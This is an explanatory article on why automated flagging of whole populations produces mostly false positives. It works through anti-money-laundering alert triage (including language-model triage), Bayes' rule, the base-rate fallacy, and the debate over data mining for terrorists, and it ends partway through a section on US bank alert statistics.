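# Base rates and false positives when AI flags people across whole populations

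## How automated flagging works and how its errors are counted

Automated flagging uses software to search the records of a large population for the few people who may be breaking the law. Banks search payments for money laundering, and police forces and intelligence agencies search their own and other people's databases for suspects. The software produces alerts, which are flags on a person, an account or a transaction, but it cannot establish guilt. The alerts then go through triage, the practitioners' term for deciding which to close, watch or investigate. Language models now do some of this triage.

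Automated systems flag some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Because the guilty are a tiny fraction of almost any general population, software that is rarely wrong about any one person can still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. The size of the problem is easy to misjudge because banks and statisticians use the same words for different measures. Anti-money-laundering (AML) work illustrates both how flagging works and how its terms get confused. International standards require banks in nearly every country to monitor their customers' payments and report any that look suspicious, and most large banks do this in much the same way.

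### From a bank transfer to a police file

Suppose a nurse's account normally receives her salary of $4,000 a month. Then $60,000 arrives from an account her bank has never dealt with, and within two days $55,000 of it goes to a third party. The account records would look the same whether she had inherited money and paid the deposit on a house or was a money mule, someone who lets criminals pass funds through their account.

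The payments go through at once, but copies of the records reach the bank's monitoring platform later, usually in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so in most cases the money has moved on before any software examines it. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which draws on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and others, reports that most platforms apply fixed rules, such as one that flags large sums leaving an account soon after they arrive. Banks set different thresholds for different types of customer. Some platforms also compare an account with its own past or with the accounts of similar customers. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, treat all of this as one operation, in which the system should estimate the probability that some activity ought to be reported and raise an alarm when the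 estimate reaches a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it catches more launderers but also flags more innocent customers, such as nurses who have inherited money.

The rules are based on limited knowledge. When a fraud victim calls the bank, the bank learns that its software missed something. But as one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card," so the bank gets no similar notice when the software misses money laundering.

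The nurse's transfers trip the rule, and the platform creates an alert. In the largest banks, three levels of staff may handle it. Level 1 staff dismiss the obvious false alarms. Banks often fill these teams with new graduates in offshore centres, and a former investigator compared the work to "drinking from a fire hose". At level 2, an analyst checks whether there are grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for information. A solicitor's letter about the inheritance would probably end the matter. If it does not, the case goes to level 3, where more experienced investigators, often former police or military, can close it, order a fresh review of the customer, or recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

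The standard for filing a report is deliberately low. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, an examiners' manual from the FFIEC, a council of US federal bank regulators, sets out the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve money laundering or other illegal activity. An alert alone does not amount to suspicion. The manual gives an inheritance and a property sale as examples of harmless events that can trigger alerts, and the 30-day deadline for filing starts only after a review has found the activity suspicious. The decision to file is "an inherently subjective judgment", and the bank need not confirm that a crime took place, because law enforcement is responsible for investigating. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, so if it files one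 on our nurse, she will not learn of it from the bank and cannot correct it.

The SAR then goes to a national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's FinCEN, and the unit passes reports on to police and prosecutors. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey in which only about 10% of reports had immediate investigative value, and former police officials who put the share at 1–2%. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that banks receive little feedback on their reports. Alerts that don't lead to a report leave even less of a record. Guidance from the US credit union regulator NCUA (2025) and other agencies encourages institutions to document a decision not to file but does not require it, and says that a short statement is usually enough. For most alerts, then, the last recorded outcome is the bank's decision to report or dismiss them. Developers use these decisions as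 labels to train later software, and evaluators score the software against them, although either label can be wrong.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can join this chain at several points, and its mistakes do different damage at each.

Writing is the most modest use of language models. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a set of AI agents that draft suspicious activity reports (SARs). Another agent checks the quality of the narrative, and human investigators revise the draft. The main danger they name is that a fluent model makes facts up. Other systems write earlier in the process, when an alert is raised. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, recommends in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that language models summarize why a complex system raised an alert and suggest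 what the investigator should do next.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules in which a language model explains each alert in prose. Analysts liked the explanations because they drew attention to warning signs that the team did not usually monitor. They also thought the model could pick out alerts where little money had moved but the behaviour looked suspicious, so that the bank could watch those accounts for a few weeks. The model's text would then influence who stays under observation.

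Triage proper consists of ranking alerts and closing them. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) separates prioritisation, which puts the alerts in order, from suppression, which removes the low-scoring ones from the queue. A launderer wrongly given a low score will still be reviewed under prioritisation if staff reach the bottom of the list, but not under suppression. The paper's model was a conventional classifier, and Redhead found some banks already letting such algorithms close alerts in 2020. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) uses a language model instead. The system collects the bank's policy guidance, the customer's background, the reason for the alert and a map of linked transactions. The model must then recommend an outcome, cite the evidence for it, and separately list what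 contradicts it or is missing. Finally, the system alters a plausible detail of the case and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change coherently.

The most ambitious possibility is a model that reads the raw records itself. A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI* describes what may be the nearest commercial product, an agent that gathers evidence from a bank's systems, compares it with known patterns of money laundering and brings the higher-risk cases to an investigator. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were among the first to work with it. The agent supports investigations and does not search every customer's records, but a model that can read one customer's records could in principle be run on all of them.

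The number of mistakes depends heavily on whether the model sorts alerts or reads everyone's records. At an error rate of 1%, a model that sorts 500,000 alerts makes 5,000 mistakes, all about people whom the rules had already flagged. At the same rate, reading the records of 50 million account holders produces 500,000 mistakes. The best argument for letting the model read the raw records is that a model that only sorts alerts cannot find anyone the rules missed.

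### Four measures from one table

Suppose a country has 50 million account holders, and 5,000 of them are laundering money. The 5,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true number. A system screens all the account holders and flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real cases | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Innocent people | 499,950 | 49,495,050 | 49,995,000 |
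| Total | 504,450 | 49,495,550 | 50,000,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that really is what the system looks for: 5,000 out of 50 million, or 1 in 10,000.
- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags: 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent people that the system flags: 499,950 out of 49,995,000, or 1%.
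- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: 4,500 out of 504,450, or about 0.9%.

A system that catches nine in ten launderers and wrongly flags one in a hundred innocent people therefore still produces 111 false flags for every correct one. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many people are in each row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on their relative sizes, and here the innocent row has almost ten thousand times as many people as the launderer row.

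Overall accuracy, the share of people whom the system classifies correctly, is close to useless in this setting because software that never flagged anyone would score 99.99%, higher than the 99.0% in the example.

Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so a system can score high and still have very low precision. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) makes this point for a setting where about 1 transaction in 1,000 is laundering, and proposes measures that better reflect investigators' work. One is sensitivity at a threshold where 90% of the alerts are correct. Another is the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions. In the example above, the equivalent figure would be about 101 alerts per 10,000 people, of which one is correct.

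When real records replace the invented table, the unit being counted has to stay fixed. A bank can flag clients, accounts or single transactions, and one client may have several accounts and thousands of transactions, so the base rate per transaction is a poor guide to the base rate per person. Eddin and colleagues converted labels for individual transfers into labels for accounts by marking an account as suspicious for any day on which it took part in a reported transfer. This marked the accounts at both ends of the transfer, whichever party had aroused the suspicion. The example used here counts people throughout.

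The other complication is that no bank can fill in the whole table. A bank knows whom it flagged and which of those people it reported, but its records don't distinguish the 500 launderers the system missed from the 49 million innocent people. The Wolfsberg Group statement therefore defines recall using "all known instances of suspicious activity". This is the best a bank can do, but it probably overstates the system's recall, because the denominator leaves out launderers nobody noticed. Banks also commonly treat the share of alerts that end in a SAR as the system's precision, though a SAR records a suspicion and doesn't establish guilt.

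### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

People in the AML industry often say that their systems have a false-positive rate of 95%. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on monitoring systems, gives an average of 90–95%, and Jensen and Iosifidis cite a figure of over 98%. Redhead explains that the industry defines this rate as the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious. In the terms used here, this is the share of false alerts, or one minus precision. Statisticians use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of innocent customers who are flagged, which is far below 95%.

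Both usages appear in the same industry. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells screening data to banks, and the glossary entry in its *False Positives* divides false positives by all legitimate transactions, as a statistics textbook would.

The gap between the two is very large when real cases are rare. The table below holds the 50 million account holders, the 5,000 launderers and the 90% sensitivity constant, and varies only the number of innocent people flagged.

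| System | Correct flags | False flags | Share of innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The running example | 4,500 | 499,950 | 1% | 99.1% |
| "95%" in the industry's sense | 4,500 | 85,500 | 0.17% | 95% |
| "95%" in the statistical sense | 4,500 | 47,495,250 | 95% | 99.99% |

A "95% false-positive rate" can thus describe a system that flags 85,500 innocent people or one that flags 47 million, depending on the denominator. The first system flags about one-sixth as many innocent people as the system whose published false-positive rate is 1%. Anyone who compared those two published rates without checking the denominators would pick the system that flags more innocent people.

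Claims of improvement are ambiguous in the same way. Redhead's interviewees credited automation and machine learning with reducing false-positive rates by 40–50%. A vendor could say it had halved false positives after halving either the number of false alerts or their share of all alerts. If 950 of 1,000 alerts are wrong, and the software removes half of those while keeping all 50 correct ones, 475 false alerts remain and their share falls from 95% to about 90%. To halve the share to 47.5%, the software would have to remove about 905 of the 950 false alerts.

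Eddin and colleagues use "false positive" in both senses within one paper. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts in their data from a real bank were suspicious, which they describe as over 97% false positives. They then tune their triage model to a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning that it keeps 20% of the innocent alerts, and at that setting it detects over 90% of the suspicious ones. If 1,000 alerted accounts include 30 suspicious and 970 innocent ones, the model keeps 27 of the suspicious accounts and 194 of the innocent ones. The analysts' queue shrinks from 1,000 to 221, but about 88% of the
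remaining alerts are still false, and three suspicious accounts are no longer in the queue. Both the 20% and the 90% cover only accounts that the rules had already flagged, so they don't measure what share of all the bank's customers comes under suspicion or how many launderers the rules missed.

### The base-rate fallacy

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a launderer, and a system catches 90% of launderers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a launderer is then 0.9%, though many people would put it at around 90%. Psychologists call this error the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a case by the specific evidence about it and neglecting how common such cases are. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it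 described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, even though the proportions were reversed. With no sketch at all, subjects correctly answered 30% and 70%, but when a sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, the typical answer in both groups was 50%, so even useless information led people to neglect the base rate.

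In the best-known demonstration, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was green, in a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. Tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 blue ones green, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found that the median answer among her respondents was 80%. About 36% of them gave the witness's reliability as their answer, and only about 10% came close to the right figure.

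*The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the journal version, develops her explanation that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item dominate. The witness's report seems more relevant than the 85% base rate because it is about this particular cab rather than cabs in general. When she changed the problem so that the base rate seemed to apply to the individual case, people largely stopped neglecting it. In one version, two motors drive a pumping station, one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and an imperfect test points to the other. The arithmetic is the same as in the taxi problem, and the median answer was 40%. People can evidently combine the two kinds of information when both seem to be about the individual case.

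Bar-Hillel's account suggests that a reviewer would tend to trust an alert too much, because the alert is about a particular customer and what she did, while the base rate is about millions of people. Her 1977 report cited a warning about this kind of screening from the psychologist David Lykken, who had pointed out in 1975 that even a highly accurate polygraph is very likely to give wrong diagnoses when a company tests its entire workforce and only a fraction of the employees have done anything wrong.

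## What probability theory says about searching for rare cases

The monitoring system in the running example flags 111 innocent people for every launderer. Writing the same calculation as odds makes it easy to work out how accurate a system must be to do better.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

In the example, the odds that a randomly chosen account holder is a launderer are 5,000 to 49,995,000, or 1 to 9,999. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag is 90 times as likely for a launderer as for an innocent person. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, becomes a single multiplication:

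*odds after a flag = (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate) × odds before the flag*

Here that gives 90 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is the 0.9% precision found earlier.

A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence. If a bank knew that exactly one of ten employees had stolen from it, the odds that any given employee was the thief would be 1 to 9, and a flag from a detector with that ratio would raise them to 10 to 1, a precision of 91%. Similarly, the US National Academies concluded in *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) that the polygraph separates lies from truth at rates well above chance in investigations of specific events, but that the government should not rely on it to screen employees for spies. According to the full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the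 threshold for calling a result positive, and the base rate.

Turning the formula round gives the false-positive rate that a chosen precision demands:

*required false-positive rate = sensitivity × odds before the flag × (1 − precision) ÷ precision*

For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.9 × 1/9,999, or about 0.009%. The example system's rate is 1%, so it would have to flag about 111 times fewer innocent people while still catching as many launderers.

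| Precision wanted | False-positive rate needed | Innocent people flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.17% | 85,500 |
| 10% | 0.081% | 40,500 |
| 50% | 0.009% | 4,500 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 500 |

When cases are rare, raising sensitivity improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate. If the system caught every launderer, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small office network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught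 only 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, that share would drop slightly, to 58%.

The other way to raise precision is to search a group in which the rare cases are more common. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, rearranges the formula to give the largest population that a system can search at a chosen precision. In the running example, the limit for a precision of 50% is about 450,000 people. A bank that could somehow narrow its 50 million customers to 450,000 without excluding any launderers would reach that precision with the same software.

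A search for rare cases can work if its false-positive rate is low enough compared with the base rate. Pollanen gives the example of DNA, where the chance that an innocent person's profile matches is around one in a trillion or less. A search of a million profiles will then produce practically no coincidental matches, so a match remains powerful evidence even though only one person in the database may be guilty. However, nothing in a bank's records is as distinctive as a DNA profile.

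### Screening the same people again

A false-positive rate of 0.01% would be close to good enough, since it would give the system in the example a precision of about 47%. But a bank that screens its customers every month will screen each of them 120 times in ten years. If the errors are independent, an innocent customer's chance of at least one false flag over that period is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the system will have flagged about 596,000 innocent people across the country. If the errors always fall on the same people, the total after ten years is still 5,000.

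Both versions produce about 600,000 false alerts over a decade. In one, nearly every alert concerns a new person, and in the other the system flags the same 5,000 people every month. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, since our nurse inherits money once but a restaurant owner deposits a lot of cash every month. A bank could find out where its own system falls by counting how many of this month's alerts concern customers it has flagged before, which the monthly false-positive rate doesn't show.

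Repeated checks can also help the searcher, if the system adds up the evidence over time instead of judging each month separately. The data-mining researcher Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro made this argument in defence of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorist plots. In *Can Total Information Awareness work* (2002), he imagines a thousand coins, one of which lands heads only a quarter of the time. After 30 flips of each coin, about 100 coins have come up heads 11 times or fewer, and 99 of them are fair. After 300 flips, the biased coin is almost certainly the only one with 110 heads or fewer. With 19 biased coins among 300 million, he estimates that 300 flips of each coin would narrow the search to about 2,000 coins, and 600 flips would probably isolate the biased ones.

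The coin example assumes that each flip is independent of the last. A fair coin's unlucky streak averages out over more flips, but an honest restaurant owner keeps depositing cash, so she looks more suspicious the longer the system watches her. More data removes errors caused by chance, but not errors that arise because some innocent people routinely behave in ways that resemble guilt.

### Coincidences among many indicators

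The number of things a system looks for also affects how many false alerts it produces. Suppose it checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places or types of payment, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching all 15 indicators in a set chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. Pollanen points out that a system may instead flag anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000, and there are nearly 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 indicators. An innocent person matches five on average, and the number of matches follows a Poisson distribution, a bell-like curve around five. The chance of reaching 15 is 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts per million innocent people.

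False alerts increase quickly as the agency collects more data. If it doubles the indicators to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and false alerts rise from 226 to about 83,000 per million. In one of Pollanen's examples, a border-security system starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false match, and flags anyone with five matches. If the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller reaches the threshold in about four years.

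These figures assume that matches are independent. In practice they cluster, because someone who passes one flagged location probably also passes the one next door, and clustering makes very high counts more common. Pollanen roughly estimates that 10,000 location cells across a city may carry only as much information as 64 independent ones. An agency also finds more chance matches for people it holds more data on.

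Pollanen's conclusion that such systems inevitably fail is stronger than his arithmetic supports. He counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person, a standard that few screening programmes could meet or need to meet. Applied to the 50 million account holders, his rate of 0.0226% would mean about 11,300 false flags. If the system also caught 90% of the launderers, its precision would be 28%, far better than in the running example. That 90% is an assumption, since his main analysis deals only with innocent people.

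*Mining of Massive Datasets*, a textbook by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives an example of the same kind of coincidence. An agency looks for conspirators by searching for pairs of people who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. There are a billion people, each of whom spends one day in 100 at one of 100,000 hotels, and the records cover 1,000 days. The chance that two particular people coincide on two particular days is only 1 in 10¹⁸. But there are 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days, so the agency should expect to find 250,000 innocent pairs. If there were also ten pairs of real conspirators, they would be very hard to pick out. The book recommends calculating how many hits random data would produce before running any search. If that number far exceeds the number of real cases, the agency should expect almost every hit to be false.

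If the search requires a pair to have stayed at the same hotel on three days instead of two, the expected number of innocent pairs falls, in theory, from 250,000 to about 0.08. In a real hotel register, the search would still return married couples who take holidays together.

### Adding a second stage

Most systems do not act on the first flag, and each later check can improve the odds. Suppose a second stage, perhaps a language model, reviews the 504,450 people flagged in the running example and passes on 90% of the launderers and 5% of the innocent people. That leaves 4,050 launderers and about 25,000 innocent people, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. A third stage with the same rates would raise it to about 74%. Each stage also loses some launderers, leaving 81% of the original number after two stages and 73% after three.

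The weak point in this calculation is the 5% false-positive rate, which has to hold for innocent people the first stage has already flagged. They are harder to clear than ordinary customers. If the second stage tends to make the same mistakes as the first and passes half of the false alerts, about 250,000 innocent people remain flagged and precision is only 1.6%. A developer who tested the second stage on a random sample of customers could accurately report a 5% false-positive rate and still get 1.6% precision in use.

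How much the errors overlap probably depends on whether the second stage uses new information. A language model that rereads the transactions that triggered the rule will find the same large sum passing quickly through the nurse's account. An analyst who asks her for the solicitor's letter gets information that was not in those transactions. A more capable model would help if the first stage had misread the records, but it could not identify the money as an inheritance if the records do not mention one.

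Waiting is another way to get a second look. The operations-research paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies of waiting for further signals before responding. Similarly, a bank could watch an account for a few more weeks. This helps with the nurse, whose account will stop setting off the alarm, but not with the restaurant owner, whose account will set it off again.

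### The argument that data mining cannot find terrorists

The best-known application of this arithmetic is an argument against searching a whole population's data for terrorists. Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness in 2003, but later press reports suggested that similar work had continued elsewhere and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was eavesdropping on a large scale. Several critics then made much the same case, which runs as follows:

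1. Terrorists are an extremely small share of the population.
2. No detector can be accurate enough to make up for this, because there have been too few attacks to learn from and each was different.
3. Nearly everyone the system flags will therefore be innocent.
4. Following up each flag takes investigators' time and intrudes on the person's life.
5. Investigators would find more terrorists by pursuing the leads they already have.

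The critics concluded that governments should not screen whole populations for terrorists. Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, gave the clearest numbers, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Rudmin supposed that 1,000 terrorists lived among 300 million Americans, and that the NSA's system caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else. Only 1.3% of the people it flagged would be terrorists. If it caught 70% of terrorists, that share would be 2.3%. If it caught 90% and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, the share would be 23%, which Rudmin still called useless.

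Schneier (2006), in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, reached much larger figures by counting events. He assumed a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of which belonged to real plots. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce a billion false alarms for every real plot, and 27 million a day in total. A rate of one in a million would still produce about 2,750 a day. These totals overstate the work, because Schneier treated every event as a separate case and assumed that each plot leaves a single trace. An agency would combine the events that concern one person, as banks do with alerts on one customer. Rudmin's calculation is better because it counts people. Neither author knew the error rates of any real system, and the false-positive rates they tried range from one in 100 to one in a million.

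The claim about learning comes mainly from *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, a policy director at the libertarian Cato Institute. They note that models for detecting credit-card fraud learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years. An agency could search for anything unusual instead, but terrorists could evade that search by behaving normally.

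Jonas and Harper base their case for using leads on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of the hijackers were already suspects and living in the United States under their own names, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book. The FBI gave the search for one of the two to a single agent, as a routine matter with a 30-day deadline. Jonas and Harper argue that a private investigator could have found both men from public records, and that their shared addresses, credit cards and frequent-flyer numbers led to the other hijackers.

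### Replies to the argument

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about what a flag is for. Kim Taipale, the head of a technology-policy research centre, gave the fullest reply in his 2007 Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepted that a single pass through the population would produce mostly false positives. In his example, a 99.9% accurate classifier finds 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists and flags about 300,000 innocent people.

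If a flag only leads to a cheap and harmless check, low precision may not matter. Schneier uses credit cards as his example of data mining that works, because a false alarm leads only to a phone call that most customers don't mind. Card fraud is also far more common than terrorism. He cites a survey in which about 1% of cards suffered fraud each year, a base rate thousands of times higher than Rudmin's 1 in 300,000. And the cardholder can say at once whether she made the purchase, so the company learns whether its software was right. In money laundering cases, the first check also does little harm, since an analyst can close an alert without the customer ever knowing, but the bank seldom learns whether the alert was right, as with terrorism.

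Another reply is that a weak flag still narrows the search. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that a precision of 1% means checking 100 people to find one terrorist, "which seems rather useful to me". An NSA data miner quoted by Abbott Analytics (2010) expected to be wrong 99% of the time but preferred that to guessing at random. Piatetsky-Shapiro noted that police hunting the Washington sniper in 2002 received over 20,000 tips, of which seven were good leads. Taipale measures this by *lift*, the share of real cases among the people flagged divided by the share in the whole population. The system in the running example has a lift of 89.

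After the 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched American records for people who fitted his idea of a terrorist, using ethnicity and religion among other criteria. His list had 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that over 99% of the list was wrong. By Taipale's measure the result was extraordinary, because hijackers made up about one in 16 million of the population (19 in 300 million) but one in 240 of the list, a lift of about 66,000. But the attackers and their methods were already known when Asher made the list, so it is little evidence that he could have found them beforehand. Jonas and Harper are right to discount the list for that reason, but not because over 99% of the names were wrong.

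Lift is also limited because it compares the system with picking people at random, which no police force does. Its defenders tend to overlook this. Investigating a flag with a one-in-100 chance of being right takes time that could go to investigating the associate of a known terrorist. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) therefore held that governments need a stricter test for such programmes than "it's better than doing nothing".

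Taipale's main reply was that real systems work in stages. They start with a higher-risk group, apply a quick, inclusive screen, and then use slower, more accurate methods on whoever remains. When a later stage confirms a case, investigators can trace that person's contacts and find accomplices that an earlier stage missed. He cited research in which models of such systems greatly reduced false positives and missed almost no real cases, but conceded that real systems needed more study. The benefit of this design depends on how much the stages' errors overlap.

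He also disputed the claim that there are no examples to learn from. Attacks are rare, but preparatory acts such as identity theft, weapons purchases and suspicious money transfers are more common, and an agency could train a detector for each. This would help with the shortage of examples but do less for precision, because most people who commit identity theft are not terrorists.

The argument succeeds against a system that identifies terrorists by itself, but less clearly against one that helps investigators decide where to look. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion. It called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", but thought that searches for known patterns could help agencies deploy scarce investigators, provided that nobody was arrested, searched or denied rights because of a data-mining result alone.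 Even Jonas had written earlier in 2006, in a blog post that Taipale quotes, that data mining could be "quite useful for triaging" when a government had too many subjects to pursue, such as hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas.

### The comparison with medical screening

Both sides draw on medicine, where doctors have long tested for rare diseases. Jonas and Harper imagine a test that detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Testing 300 million people would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Precision would be 9%, ten times that of the running example, but most people would probably still object to the biopsies.

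Doctors nonetheless have some advantages over banks and intelligence agencies. A biopsy can usually establish whether a patient has the disease, whereas a bank's investigation ends in a suspicion. Researchers can measure how common a disease is by giving a definitive test to a random sample of people, but no such test exists for money laundering or terrorism. Patients generally agree to the test and have no reason to cheat. A patient who tests positive normally hears about it and can ask for another test, while the bank may not tell the nurse about the report it has filed on her.

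### Setting a threshold from the costs

Whether a given precision is acceptable depends on what each outcome is worth. Let *C* be the cost of a false flag, including both the investigator's time and the harm to the innocent person. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct flag, meaning the damage that following it up would prevent, less the cost of doing so. This is also what the agency loses by missing the case. If *p* is the probability that a particular person is a real case, a flag does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

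*p > C ÷ (B + C)*

If catching a launderer is worth 200 times the cost of a false flag, the bank should review anyone whose probability of laundering money exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. At that ratio, a system with a precision of 0.9% is worth running.

The bank's threshold may still be wrong, because the rule applies to each flag and precision is an average over all of them. Suppose a stricter setting of the same software would catch 80% of launderers and flag 0.2% of innocent people. The table shows the net benefit of each setting, where one unit is the harm done by one false flag.

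| Setting | Launderers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 4,000 | 99,990 | 700,010 |
| Loose | 4,500 | 499,950 | 400,050 |

Both settings are better than doing nothing, but the loose one is much worse than the strict one. It catches 500 more launderers but adds 399,960 false flags. That is about 800 for each extra launderer, and the bank considers catching a launderer worth only 200. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The bank should loosen the threshold only while the curve's slope is greater than the odds against a random person being a launderer, multiplied by *C* ÷ *B*. Here that product is 9,999 ÷ 200, or about 50, and the slope between the two settings is only 12.5.

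Each consequence needs its own probability threshold. A glance at the file does the customer almost no harm, so a 0.5% probability of laundering may justify it. If freezing an innocent person's account does as much harm as freezing a launderer's does good, the bank should freeze an account only if the probability is above 50%. This weighing of harm against benefit supports Taipale's principle that a match should only start an inquiry and never trigger serious consequences automatically.

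The rule also requires a reliable probability for each person, but many systems supply only a score. A bank can still rank its alerts by score and review them in that order until its staff run out of time, which is defensible if it cannot add staff. The size of the team then determines how many innocent people are reviewed and how many launderers go free, so the bank has in effect decided how much each kind of error matters without discussing it.

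### What theory cannot settle

These formulas all need inputs that probability theory cannot supply. Precision is roughly proportional to the base rate when real cases are rare, so if the country had 50,000 launderers instead of 5,000, the precision in the running example would be about 8% instead of 0.9%. Nobody knows which number of launderers is closer to the truth. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate, but confirming a rate as low as 0.009% takes a very large sample. Measuring how much the errors of different stages or months overlap requires data on the system in use. Wrongdoers also respond to screening. Jonas and Harper expect terrorists to blend in, while Taipale argues that evasion creates signs of its own, as when British forces in Northern Ireland put up a roadblock and watched the side roads.

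The costs are no easier to establish. In a cost-benefit analysis of NSA surveillance, summarized by Econlib, Charles Hooper multiplies the reduction in the probability of an attack by the damage averted and concludes that the programme costs far more than it is worth. The method is sound, but someone who believed the surveillance prevented more attacks could use it to reach the opposite conclusion.

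Some of the missing facts may exist in government files. When the Senate asked in 2007 whether data mining had prevented any attacks, Harper replied that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used it, let alone whether it worked. A year later, the National Research Council committee, whose members included a former defense secretary, reported little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use.

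## What bank records show about money-laundering alerts

Intelligence agencies publish little about the errors in their searches, but banks count their alerts, their suspicious activity reports and sometimes the police inquiries they receive. Large US banks file about one report for every 25 alerts. Their records show much less about whether the people they reported were guilty, or how many launderers the software never flagged.

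### From alerts to police inquiries

The fullest US counts come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks, each with assets of roughly $50 billion or more. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). They employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance. Among the banks that track police inquiries, the median bank received inquiries about 4% of its SARs.

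Multiplying the two percentages (4% of 4% is 0.16%, or one alert in 625) does not give a reliable estimate of the share of alerts that the police follow up. The number of SARs equals 4% of the number of alerts, but one SAR may cover several alerts about the same customer, and some SARs begin with a tip from branch staff, without an alert. The follow-up figure is also a median, which gives a small bank as much weight as a large one. If three banks file 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 SARs, and the police follow up 2%, 4% and 10% of them, the median is 4%, but the police have followed up only about 2.3% of all the SARs.

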